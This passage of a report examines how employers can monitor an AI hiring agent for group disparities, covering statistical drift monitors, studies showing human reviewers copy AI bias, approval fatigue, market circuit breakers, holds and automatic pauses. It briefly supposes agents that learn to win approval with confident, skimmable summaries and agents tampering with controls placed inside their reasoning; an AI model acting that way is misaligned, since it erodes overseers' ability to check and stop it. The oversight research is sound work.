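A language-model agent creates the opposite danger, because the method assumes that the same input always gets the same output, and the agent's scores can vary between runs. If this noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier example, the most extreme of 100 equivalent copies will differ from the average by about 7.5 points. The employer should therefore resubmit both the original and the suspicious copy several times. Testing 100 copies of every application would also take a million extra runs a day, so to limit the cost, the employer might check only a sample or the cases that people plan to review.

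Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, avoid the extra runs by comparing each new case with earlier real ones. Their tool, Clemont, finds past inputs that were close to the new one but led to a different output, and lists them for a person to examine. It took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision on models with more than 350 million parameters. Training models to treat similar inputs alike reduced the number of such conflicts, but many remained.

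Clemont can find a problem only if a similar enough applicant has already applied. Its results also depend heavily on the definition of similarity. If the measure treats a career break as a major difference, Clemont would never compare two applicants who differ only in that respect, so it would miss the penalty for breaks.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A monitor can calculate selection rates as soon as the agent decides, but it can't calculate error rates until it learns which decisions were correct. If an employer needs six months to learn whether a new employee is good at the job, it can't detect a gap in true positive rates until at least six months after the gap begins. At 600 lost interviews a day, B would lose about 108,000 by then. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also found that audits of equal opportunity, which compare true positive rates, needed considerably more cases than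 audits of selection rates because they use only qualified people.

Scores can give an earlier warning. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) monitors the full range of scores in each group without waiting for outcomes. It divides each group's ranked scores into equal-sized bands and compares the average in each band, such as the top tenth of one group with the top tenth of the other. This can reveal a difference that the current cut-off hides. In one illustration, about 95% of both groups pass at one cut-off, but at a slightly different one the rates are 60% and 90%. The developer still has to choose how large a difference triggers an alert, and similar scores do not show that the agent is equally accurate for both groups.

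Rejected applicants are harder to monitor because the employer never learns most of their outcomes. The random 1% sample suggested earlier helps, but evidence from it accumulates slowly. If the agent rejects 300 qualified members of B a day, as in the earlier table of error rates, the sample would include about three of them. After 30 days, even if the employer knew which of the applicants it advanced were qualified, its estimate of B's true positive rate would be 80%, plus or minus 3.3 points.

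Each sampled rejection has to count for 100 real ones. The betting test can handle such weights, but Chugg and colleagues' method has to shrink every bet to allow for the largest weight, which delays the alarm. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, note that estimating a system's effects requires additional assumptions when its decisions influence later outcomes or determine which outcomes anyone observes. Without a random sample, the employer would have to assume that rejected applicants resemble the advanced ones in some respect, which is doubtful when the agent chose between them for a reason.

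### Changes in who applies

The disparity between groups can grow even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose the agent advances 50% of applicants without a career break and 20% of those with one, whatever their group. If nobody has a break, both groups advance at 50%. If layoffs then leave 40% of group B's applicants with a break and none of group A's, group B's rate falls to 38%. An alarm would be correct because the disparity is real, but an employer that looked only for recent changes to the agent would not find the cause.

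A monitor can separate the two explanations by resubmitting a fixed set of old applications every day. If the agent's decisions on this set stay the same while B's selection rate falls, the applicants have probably changed. If those decisions change too, the agent is a likely cause.

Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, found a similar effect in property tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois. The county had long assessed cheaper homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes paid more tax relative to their homes' value. It introduced a machine-learning system in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022 and in the southern suburbs in 2023. The county updates assessed values only every three years, while market prices keep changing.

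Liu measures the unfairness as a slope, which is zero when assessments are equally accurate for cheap and expensive homes. In the southern suburbs, the slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 while the county's 2017 values were still in force, because prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods rose fastest. The new system then made no measurable difference there. Prices had stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising most, so the new values were too high. In Chicago, where the slope had been about −0.43, the same system removed about half of the disparity. The comparison covers only three areas, and the statistical evidence for the size of Chicago's improvement is moderate. But the first change in the southern suburbs came before any reassessment, so a new algorithm could not have caused it.

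Liu argues that regulators should time audits to changes in the market. New York's audits of hiring tools happen every year, regardless of how much the applicant pool has changed. Colorado's 2024 AI law also called for annual assessments, but a 2026 replacement dropped them.

Past decisions can also change who applies, sometimes in a way that hides the harm. If 1,250 fewer members of B apply each day, and the agent would have rejected all of them, 1,900 of the remaining 3,750 still advance. B's selection rate rises from 38% to 51% and the impact ratio passes 1.0, but the number of B's members who get interviews stays the same. An employer should therefore monitor how many people apply from each group as well as the rate at which they advance.

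### Model updates

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift in medicine as a change in a model's performance that differs between patient groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 1.74 million surgical cases from US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and tested them every quarter until 2023. They also tested versions that they recalibrated whenever the predicted risks drifted too far from the actual rates for patients as a whole.

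Without updates, the gap in accuracy between women and men grew for all three outcomes. Updating brought the readmission gap back to about its original size, partly limited the growth of the mortality gap, and had no clear effect on the pneumonia gap. Accuracy for pneumonia also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

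The choice of measure also affected the conclusion. In the original pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between women and men widened, while the calibration gap narrowed only because calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They analysed old records and did not correct for the number of comparisons, and most racial groups were too small to study. The study is still good evidence that keeping a model accurate overall does not reliably keep it fair.

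Ceross and Zhu show that the usual way of measuring whether an update changed a gap, comparing the absolute gaps before and after, can be biased. Even if two groups have the same true rate, random variation will produce some difference in their measured rates, and ignoring its direction makes the average estimated gap larger than zero. In their example, the old model has no true gap and the new one has a 5-point gap. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the average estimate of the increase is about 3 points. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate less variable, but it stays centred on about 3 points.

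In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu changed only how they calculated the confidence interval. Correct firm conclusions rose from 78 to 376, but wrong ones rose from 3 to 43, including 13 false reports that the gap had shrunk. They recommend choosing in advance how large a change must be to matter, using an interval method that suits the data, and reporting each group's rates separately. Separate rates show whether a gap closed because one group did better or the other did worse.

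An employer can also restart the betting monitor after each update, so that losses from a fair period don't delay the next alarm. But every restart brings another chance of a false alarm. With weekly updates and an alarm level of 20, the employer could expect up to 2.6 false alarms a year. At a level of 1,000, the chance of any false alarm in a year would be about 5%, and the monitor would still detect the example's 12-point gap in a little over two hours.

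## Do human reviewers catch biased decisions?

A monitor can show that one group advances less often, but someone still has to judge whether a particular rejection was wrong. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Two experiments suggest that such reviewers do little to remove an AI's bias and often reproduce it. Records from a Danish recruitment platform are more encouraging, but recruiters there could search for candidates the AI had left out, which a reviewer who only approves or reverses an agent's decisions can't do.

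### Professionals who knew the AI was biased

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of an investment to return to a lender, a stand-in for repaying a loan.

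The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict the results. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with the fair AI, with the generic AI or without AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality affected each applicant's grade.

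The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. When either AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

This weak influence still reversed the gender bias. The professionals favoured women without an AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic one. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias, and professionals with the generic AI discriminated against Italians. The participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without an AI.

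Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That fairly describes how often they followed the advice. But the generic AI pushed in the same direction every time, and a small, constant push can change the overall result even when people usually ignore it.

Thirteen participants later joined interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They believed they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than an AI could, but they had no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

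### People who copied the AI's preferences

Wilson, Sim and colleagues found much closer agreement in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited 528 people in the United States through an online platform, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, whose names and student organisations signalled their race. The fifth was an unqualified candidate, included to help hide the study's purpose and to check whether participants were paying attention.

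Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. The next three rounds came in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI and based the moderate bias on the behaviour of three real language models. With severe bias, it recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured the White candidates, and how often participants chose more White than non-White candidates:

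| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

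The widely reported figure of 90% comes from severe bias in high-status jobs. Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so the figure means they usually chose both White candidates and one other. The selection rates were therefore about 95% for White candidates and 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. The ratio was 0.71 with moderate bias and 0.99 without AI. By this calculation, even the moderately biased system would have failed the four-fifths rule despite human review.

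The equal qualifications limit what the experiment can show. Nothing in the résumés gave participants a reason to overrule the AI, so they could use its advice as a tiebreaker without choosing a weaker candidate. They might have overruled it more often if it had recommended someone clearly less qualified. Participants also picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, apparently because some were inattentive. The researchers excluded those rounds.

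When participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect groups with ideas such as high status, their choices shifted by about 13 points towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The University of Washington reports this result as a 13% drop in bias, which is a stronger claim than the paper supports. The result also concerns whom participants chose overall, so it does not show that they followed a biased AI less closely.

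Scepticism about the AI helped people resist its bias only in some cases. Among participants who called its recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed choices by 4 points on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people resist a bias more easily when they recognise it. Few recruiters would recognise a penalty on career breaks as a bias against group B.

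### Recruiters who could search for themselves

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied real decisions by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. An AI recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy, and the recruiter can check that list or skip it before searching the database with keywords and filters. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

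The study measures fairness by dividing the selection rate of women in the database by that of men.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| – those they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – those they found in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

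Recruiters' lists also became more balanced as the recruiters narrowed them down. When they checked the AI's list, the ratio was 0.73 among all the candidates they saw, 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers infer that more deliberation leads to fairer lists. However, they did not measure how long recruiters spent on each candidate, and there are other explanations. For example, if the search results ranked women too low, the women who appeared might have been better matches than the men beside them. Recruiters would then have contacted a larger share of the women by choosing the best candidates.

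The evidence that the AI made recruiters fairer is also weak. Recruiters chose when to check its list, partly based on the job's industry and difficulty. The ratio compares the people they contacted with everyone in the database, not with people qualified for that vacancy, so a list of electricians will contain few women whatever the recruiter does. If recruiters skipped the AI more often for jobs like that, the ratio without the AI would be lower for that reason alone. The reported improvement of 0.063 also doesn't match the two averages, which differ by 0.041.

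A comparison within the same vacancies is more reliable. Where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top recommendations and 0.79 among the candidates recruiters contacted from the list. Human selection was therefore associated with a better but still unequal balance.

### Why the results differ

The three studies gave reviewers different information and different powers:

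| | Joint Research Centre | Wilson and colleagues | Jobindex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | HR and banking professionals | Online participants | Working recruiters |
| Signs of group membership | Gender and nationality listed | Names and student organisations | Names, photos and gender hidden in search results |
| Available choices | One of two applicants | Three of five | Anyone in the database |
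| Quality of candidates | Varied | Equal, apart from one unqualified | Varied |

Experience alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the professionals in Italy and Germany did not prevent discrimination either. Recruiters' ability to search for candidates themselves is a better explanation. At Jobindex, the most balanced group of candidates came from the recruiters' own searches, whereas reviewers in the experiments could choose only from the candidates they were shown.

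Hiding names and photos gave Jobindex recruiters less opportunity to act on their own biases, but it also makes it less likely that they were deliberately correcting the AI's biases. Combining their searches with the AI's may have improved the balance because the two had different errors. A ratio can improve this way even if no recruiter notices a biased recommendation.

The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. For the same vacancies, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates taken from the AI's list and 0.88 for those the recruiters found themselves. This difference would be expected if part of the AI's bias had carried over into the recruiters' choices, as it did in the experiments.

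None of these studies tested an agent that takes several steps and explains its decisions. The Joint Research Centre used conventional classifiers, Wilson and colleagues simulated their AI, and Jobindex's system scores how well a CV matches a job advertisement.

### A gap between groups is not visible in one case

Even a careful reviewer can't see a disparity in a single application. The 12-point gap accounts for 600 of the hiring agent's 3,100 daily rejections from group B, but nothing identifies which 600. If the cause is a penalty on career breaks, each affected applicant has one, and the agent can give a plausible reason for the rejection. A reviewer could agree with every one of these rejections and leave the gap unchanged.

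Remembering earlier cases doesn't help much. Suppose 250 recruiters share the 10,000 daily applications, so each sees 20 from each group. On average, the agent advances 10 of the A applicants and between 7 and 8 of the B applicants. But on about one day in four, a given recruiter will see B do at least as well as A by chance. To detect the gap reliably, the recruiter would need about 270 applications per group, which would take nearly three working weeks to collect, and would have to record every applicant's group and result.

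Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had the same difficulty. Each saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations and could not tell from it how often the AI favoured one race. Their choices differed significantly from the AI's only when the bias was severe, which made the pattern visible in a single round.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Automation bias can make human review almost irrelevant. Suppose recruiters accept the hiring agent's decision in a share c of cases and decide the rest independently, advancing 44% of both groups. The gap between the groups shrinks from 12 points to 12 × c. If recruiters accept 90% of the decisions, the gap is still 10.8 points and the impact ratio is 0.78. To raise the ratio to 0.80, they would have to decide about 18.5% of the applications independently, or 1,850 a day.

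Anchoring is a related problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they saw it before forming their own view. A recruiter who opens a file marked "reject" may look for reasons to reject the candidate, even while trying to be impartial.

An AI can also shape a recruiter's view before it recommends anyone. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. Most felt they controlled hiring decisions, but the AI often wrote the job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and summarised the interviews. One recruiter described moving candidates forward "almost blindly" after an AI agent had approved them, yet still felt in control because the bot did only what it was told. A director described staff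 who used an AI-written rubric without noticing that one of its items didn't belong. A person who scores candidates with an AI-written rubric can disagree with the AI's decision and still apply the AI's criteria.

Agents often ask for permission before they act, and people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. If the agent is usually right, quick approvals rarely cause visible harm, so reviewers get little warning that their attention has slipped. Kaya and Bogers cite a related experiment on AI-assisted recruiting by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who calls the problem "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better AI.

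Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the AI. Some of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed had become reluctant to read résumés without AI help, and one junior recruiter worried about being unable to work without ChatGPT. Others said AI had taught them new skills. These are self-reports from a small group, and the researchers did not test how well the recruiters could assess candidates.

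Rejecting AI's help doesn't guarantee fairness either. Several recruiters distrusted résumés that looked too polished and relied more on "vibe checks" or their sense of who would fit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this could bring back the human biases that recruiters hoped AI would remove.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the actions an agent might take, so tests before release will miss some failures and people have to watch the agent as it works. These people must follow long plans, tool calls and explanations that appear faster than anyone can read them. As people delegate more of the work, they practise it less and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of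 automation.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the agents will learn to produce more of them. Those summaries make careful review even harder, so the next round of approvals is even less informative.

The argument is plausible, but its evidence is stronger on lapses of attention than on lasting damage. The work is a position paper with no new experiment. Many of its examples concern people who used AI to write essays or code, not people who judged an agent's decisions about others. Some are developers' accounts of their own boredom. The paper cites no study that measured the share of errors reviewers caught before and after months of overseeing an agent. Mitchell and colleagues rightly describe the feedback loop as potential.

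The Jobindex records show no sign that working with the AI made recruiters' lists less fair, though they are only a limited check on the claim of decline. When recruiters checked the AI's recommendations, the balance between women and men in their lists improved over 27 months, even though the company never retrained the AI. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's own top recommendations also became more balanced, probably because the CVs in the database changed, so the recruiters may not have caused the improvement. Gender balance also doesn't measure a recruiter's skill.

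Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions. This is a good reason to expect reviewing an agent's actions to be harder. Whether people can learn to do it well is still an empirical question, which an employer can investigate with its own reviewers.

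### What reviewers need

The EDPS considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. By that standard, neither having a reviewer nor complying with the AI Act's duty to make human oversight possible shows that oversight is effective. In a policy brief on the Act, Walter (2023) says organisations should test whether oversight works, including whether feedback improves it, and should not rely on it if it fails to prevent harm.

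**Aggregate figures.** Reviewers need to see selection rates by group for each job. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The employer should show the rates before and after human review. Suppose the agent advances 500 of 1,000 applicants from A and 380 of 1,000 from B. Reviewers then reverse some decisions:

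| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced by the agent | 500 | 380 |
| Rejections that reviewers reversed | 40 | 60 |
| Advances that reviewers reversed | 40 | 20 |
| Advanced after review | 500 | 420 |

The review reduced the gap from 12 points to 8. Reporting only the total of 160 reversals would not have shown this, because the same number could have widened the gap. The figures are a reason to look for a faulty criterion. If reviewers instead advanced members of B until the ratio looked acceptable, they would be choosing people by group, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

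**An independent first judgement.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, to avoid anchoring on it. This takes longer, and early evidence suggests people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. An employer could require this step for a random sample of cases, with names hidden where possible. Reviewers' independent decisions can still be biased. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment chose both groups about equally without an AI, at least for high-status jobs, but the Joint Research Centre's professionals favoured women and Germans. The employer therefore has to check the reviewers' own decisions for disparities too.

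Reviewers must be able to override the system without fear of repercussions and have the information they need to evaluate its decisions, according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025), which summarises EDPS advice. Formal permission is not enough if a manager judges reviewers by how many files they clear. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and assigning reviews to people who don't benefit from approving the agent's output. The professionals who put their company's interests first would also need written guidance that fairness is one of those interests, with examples of when to override.

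An employer can test reviewers by mixing invented applications with real ones, planting wrong decisions by the hiring agent in some of the invented ones, and counting how many a reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries. Each error must be visible in the file. For example, the agent might appear to have rejected an applicant who meets every requirement for lacking a licence that is listed on the second page of the résumé.

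The test also needs correct rejections, because a reviewer who reversed every rejection would catch every mistake. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 wrong rejections and 50 correct ones, and reverses 30 of the wrong ones and 5 of the correct ones. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The employer can test the reviewers for bias by giving half of the wrong rejections names from group A and the other half names from group B. Detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 50% takes about 90 wrong rejections for each group, so the employer would probably need to pool several reviewers' results. It should keep all the invented applicants out of its hiring statistics.

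Repeating the test every few months would show whether reviewers are getting worse. If they reverse fewer decisions than before, they may have stopped checking carefully, or the agent may have improved. Shorter review times could also mean less careful checking, or just that reviewers have become faster with practice. A falling catch rate on cases of similar difficulty is better evidence than either measure that a reviewer needs a break, different work or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI to maintain reviewers' skill.

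Testing reviewers with planted mistakes is workplace surveillance, and people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing more carefully. If reviewers expect the results to count against them, they might search for planted mistakes and rush through everything else. The employer can reduce this risk by varying the mistakes, using the results to improve the process before judging individuals, and telling reviewers that test cases exist but not which ones they are.

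## How can people intervene in a system that acts faster than they can review?

Reviewers can correct only the decisions they have time to read. At three minutes a case, the hiring agent's 10,000 daily decisions would take 500 hours to review, a full day's work for about 63 people. A team of ten could read 1,600 cases a day and leave the other 8,400 unreviewed, or spend about 29 seconds on each of the 10,000. People can still control an agent like this, but they have to make their most important choices before it acts, by setting limits that software enforces immediately. They then decide what should happen next.

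### What each hour of delay costs

Group B loses about 600 interviews a day because of the 12-point gap, or 25 an hour if applications arrive evenly. An employer that stopped the agent after an hour would have about 25 lost interviews to remedy, compared with 54,000 if it found the gap in a 90-day audit. With a yearly audit, the number could reach 219,000.

Detecting the gap takes time, and then someone has to notice the alarm, decide whether to believe it and stop the agent. If the alarm goes off at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, group B loses another 1,575 interviews. A faster statistical test would barely reduce that loss, but software that paused the agent when the alarm went off would prevent almost all of it.

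Smaller gaps do more harm before the alarm than larger ones. With the betting test, halving the gap halves the hourly loss but roughly quadruples the wait, so the total loss doubles:

| Selection rates, A and B | Average wait for the alarm | Interviews B loses per hour | Interviews B loses before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 38% | 1 hour | 25 | 25 |
| 50% and 44% | 4 hours | 12.5 | 50 |
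| 50% and 47% | 16 hours | 6.3 | 100 |
| 50% and 48% | 36 hours | 4.2 | 150 |

Reviewers could not prevent these losses by reading files, because evidence of a gap doesn't exist until the agent has made hundreds of decisions. The employer can either delay the effect of those decisions until that evidence exists or limit how much the agent can do in the meantime.

### How stock markets do it

For years, stock markets have used preset limits to interrupt trading. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists risk controls at brokers, pauses in the trading of single stocks, and market-wide "circuit breakers". For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close halts all US stock trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Because officials chose these percentages in advance, nobody has to argue during a crash about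 whether it is serious enough to halt trading.

Brokers' controls act before an order reaches the market. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits.

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lacked adequate controls of this kind on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old function on that server could no longer recognise when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

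Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop new orders. Its main monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

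Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these grew steadily, they passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic limit could have acted that quickly, but a person could not.

Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which caused those servers to run the faulty old function too. An employer whose agent goes wrong should therefore stop it before diagnosing the problem. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million and noted that Knight's reviews had mostly checked whether existing controls worked, without considering how the order router might malfunction.

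Automatically pausing one part of a system can also disrupt the parts that depend on it. On August 24, 2015, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. These funds trade like shares but take their value from what they hold. Without prices for their holdings, the funds' own prices fell rapidly and set off 1,278 trading halts. The SEC's study found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the situation worse, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

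The comparison between trading and hiring is imperfect. A falling price is visible at once, while a disparity in hiring becomes measurable only after hundreds of decisions, and only if someone has recorded or estimated the applicants' groups. Knight lost its own money, but a biased hiring agent mainly harms the people it rejects, so the employer may be slower to stop it. However, an employer can usually delay a rejection, whereas a trade takes effect immediately.

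### Waiting before rejections take effect

The hiring agent could decide at once, and the employer could wait before telling the rejected applicants. If the alarm goes off during the wait, the employer can withdraw the affected decisions before anyone hears about them.

The right length for the hold depends on the smallest gap the employer wants to catch in time. The betting test usually detects the 12-point gap within two hours, so a one-day hold is more than enough. A 2-point gap takes 36 hours to detect on average, and sometimes twice as long, so catching it reliably would require a hold of about three days. With a three-day hold, the employer would have about 16,800 unsent rejections at any time.

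The hold makes applicants wait longer for an answer. The employer must also keep some interview places open, because withdrawing a rejection achieves little if other applicants have already filled every place. Lenders have room for a short hold, since US rules generally give them 30 days to tell an applicant about a credit decision, but a hospital can't delay a decision about an emergency patient.

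The method also fails for jobs with few applicants, because gathering enough evidence can take months, which is longer than any applicant should wait. For those jobs, the employer has to depend more on tests before release and on combining results across similar jobs.

### Limiting how much the agent can do

A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in a given time. The hiring agent normally rejects about 233 applicants an hour. If a fault made it reject everyone, that would rise to 417, and a cap of 300 would hold back the excess rejections and alert someone. But the disparity in this example would not trigger the cap. If the agent had been advancing 50% of both groups and group B's rate then fell to 38%, hourly rejections would rise only from 208 to 233.

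A more useful limit for fairness is to give a new version of the agent only part of the work. Suppose an updated version with the 12-point gap receives 10% of applications. The monitor still needs about 206 applicants from each group, so the alarm now takes ten hours to go off, and group B still loses about 25 interviews in that time. After that, if nobody responds over the 63-hour weekend, B loses about 158 more interviews instead of 1,575.

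### Pausing automatically, and what a false pause costs

When the alarm goes off, a control outside the agent should stop the agent's decisions from taking effect, queue new applications and contact someone with the authority to act. If the alarm is about one job, the control might hold only that job's rejections, but if there are alarms about several jobs at once, it would stop the agent completely.

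Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a similar range of responses in the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, for instance, recommends a "containment ladder" that first slows an agent's use of tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases. Bengio and colleagues recommend keeping these controls outside the agent's reasoning so that the agent cannot tamper with them.

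Pausing the hiring agent on a false alarm delays answers to applicants. If an investigation takes four hours, about 1,667 applications wait in the queue. If the alarm were correct and the agent kept running for those four hours, group B would lose 100 interviews. Even if only one alarm in ten were correct, each pause would prevent the loss of ten interviews on average. Most employers should accept delays of a few hours to achieve that.

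Choosing the alarm level involves the same comparison. If the employer restarts the monitor every week, raising the level from 20 to 1,000 could avoid two or three false pauses a year and spare about 4,250 applicants a short delay. But the monitor would detect real gaps later, so about 32 more members of group B would lose interviews each time a 12-point gap appeared. If real gaps appear even once a year, an employer could reasonably prefer the lower level.

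A pause is much more disruptive in emergency triage, because patients keep arriving. A department that sees 200 patients a day and spends five minutes assessing each would need nearly 17 hours of nurses' time a day at short notice. If the hospital doesn't have that time in reserve, pausing the agent could leave patients without any assessment. It should set a higher alarm threshold for small gaps, arrange a simpler backup procedure, or have nurses continue to do the triage with the agent advising them.

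When false alarms often pause the agent, staff also learn to restart it without investigating. The employer can reduce this risk by deciding before launch who may restart the agent and what evidence they need. A recruiting manager with vacancies to fill is a poor choice to approve a restart alone.

### Which actions need approval

Approving an action before it happens gives a person the most control, but it becomes useless if there are too many requests. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, must approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to approval fatigue.

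One remedy is for the agent to ask reviewers only about actions that are rare or hard to undo. Singapore's government framework for agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries the user has set. Such actions may be few. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. If the hiring agent took ten actions per application and the same share were irreversible, reviewers would have 800 requests a day. At three minutes each, that is 40 hours of work, or a day's work for five people.

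Hiring doesn't fit this pattern, because a rejection is hard to undo once the employer sends it, and there are 5,600 a day. Approving each day's rejections would take 280 hours. Approval is more useful for choices that shape thousands of decisions, such as adding a screening criterion, moving the cut-off or installing a new model. A recruiter could spend an hour on a proposal to mark down candidates for career breaks, and ask for each group's likely selection rate before agreeing to it. But the agent may also penalise career breaks without anyone having proposed such a rule, in which case the recruiter would have no proposal to review.

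### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with agents from late 2025 and early 2026 also offers evidence on how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

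Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up earlier. The interruption rate also doesn't measure whether users caught the mistakes that mattered. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

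These findings may not apply to hiring, because Claude Code users overwhelmingly write software. A programmer can run the code and often see within minutes that it fails, but a recruiter watching a biased agent gets no such signal. Even programmers were less involved when the work was harder. In Anthropic's developer data, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with only 67% on complex ones.

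### Questions from the agent

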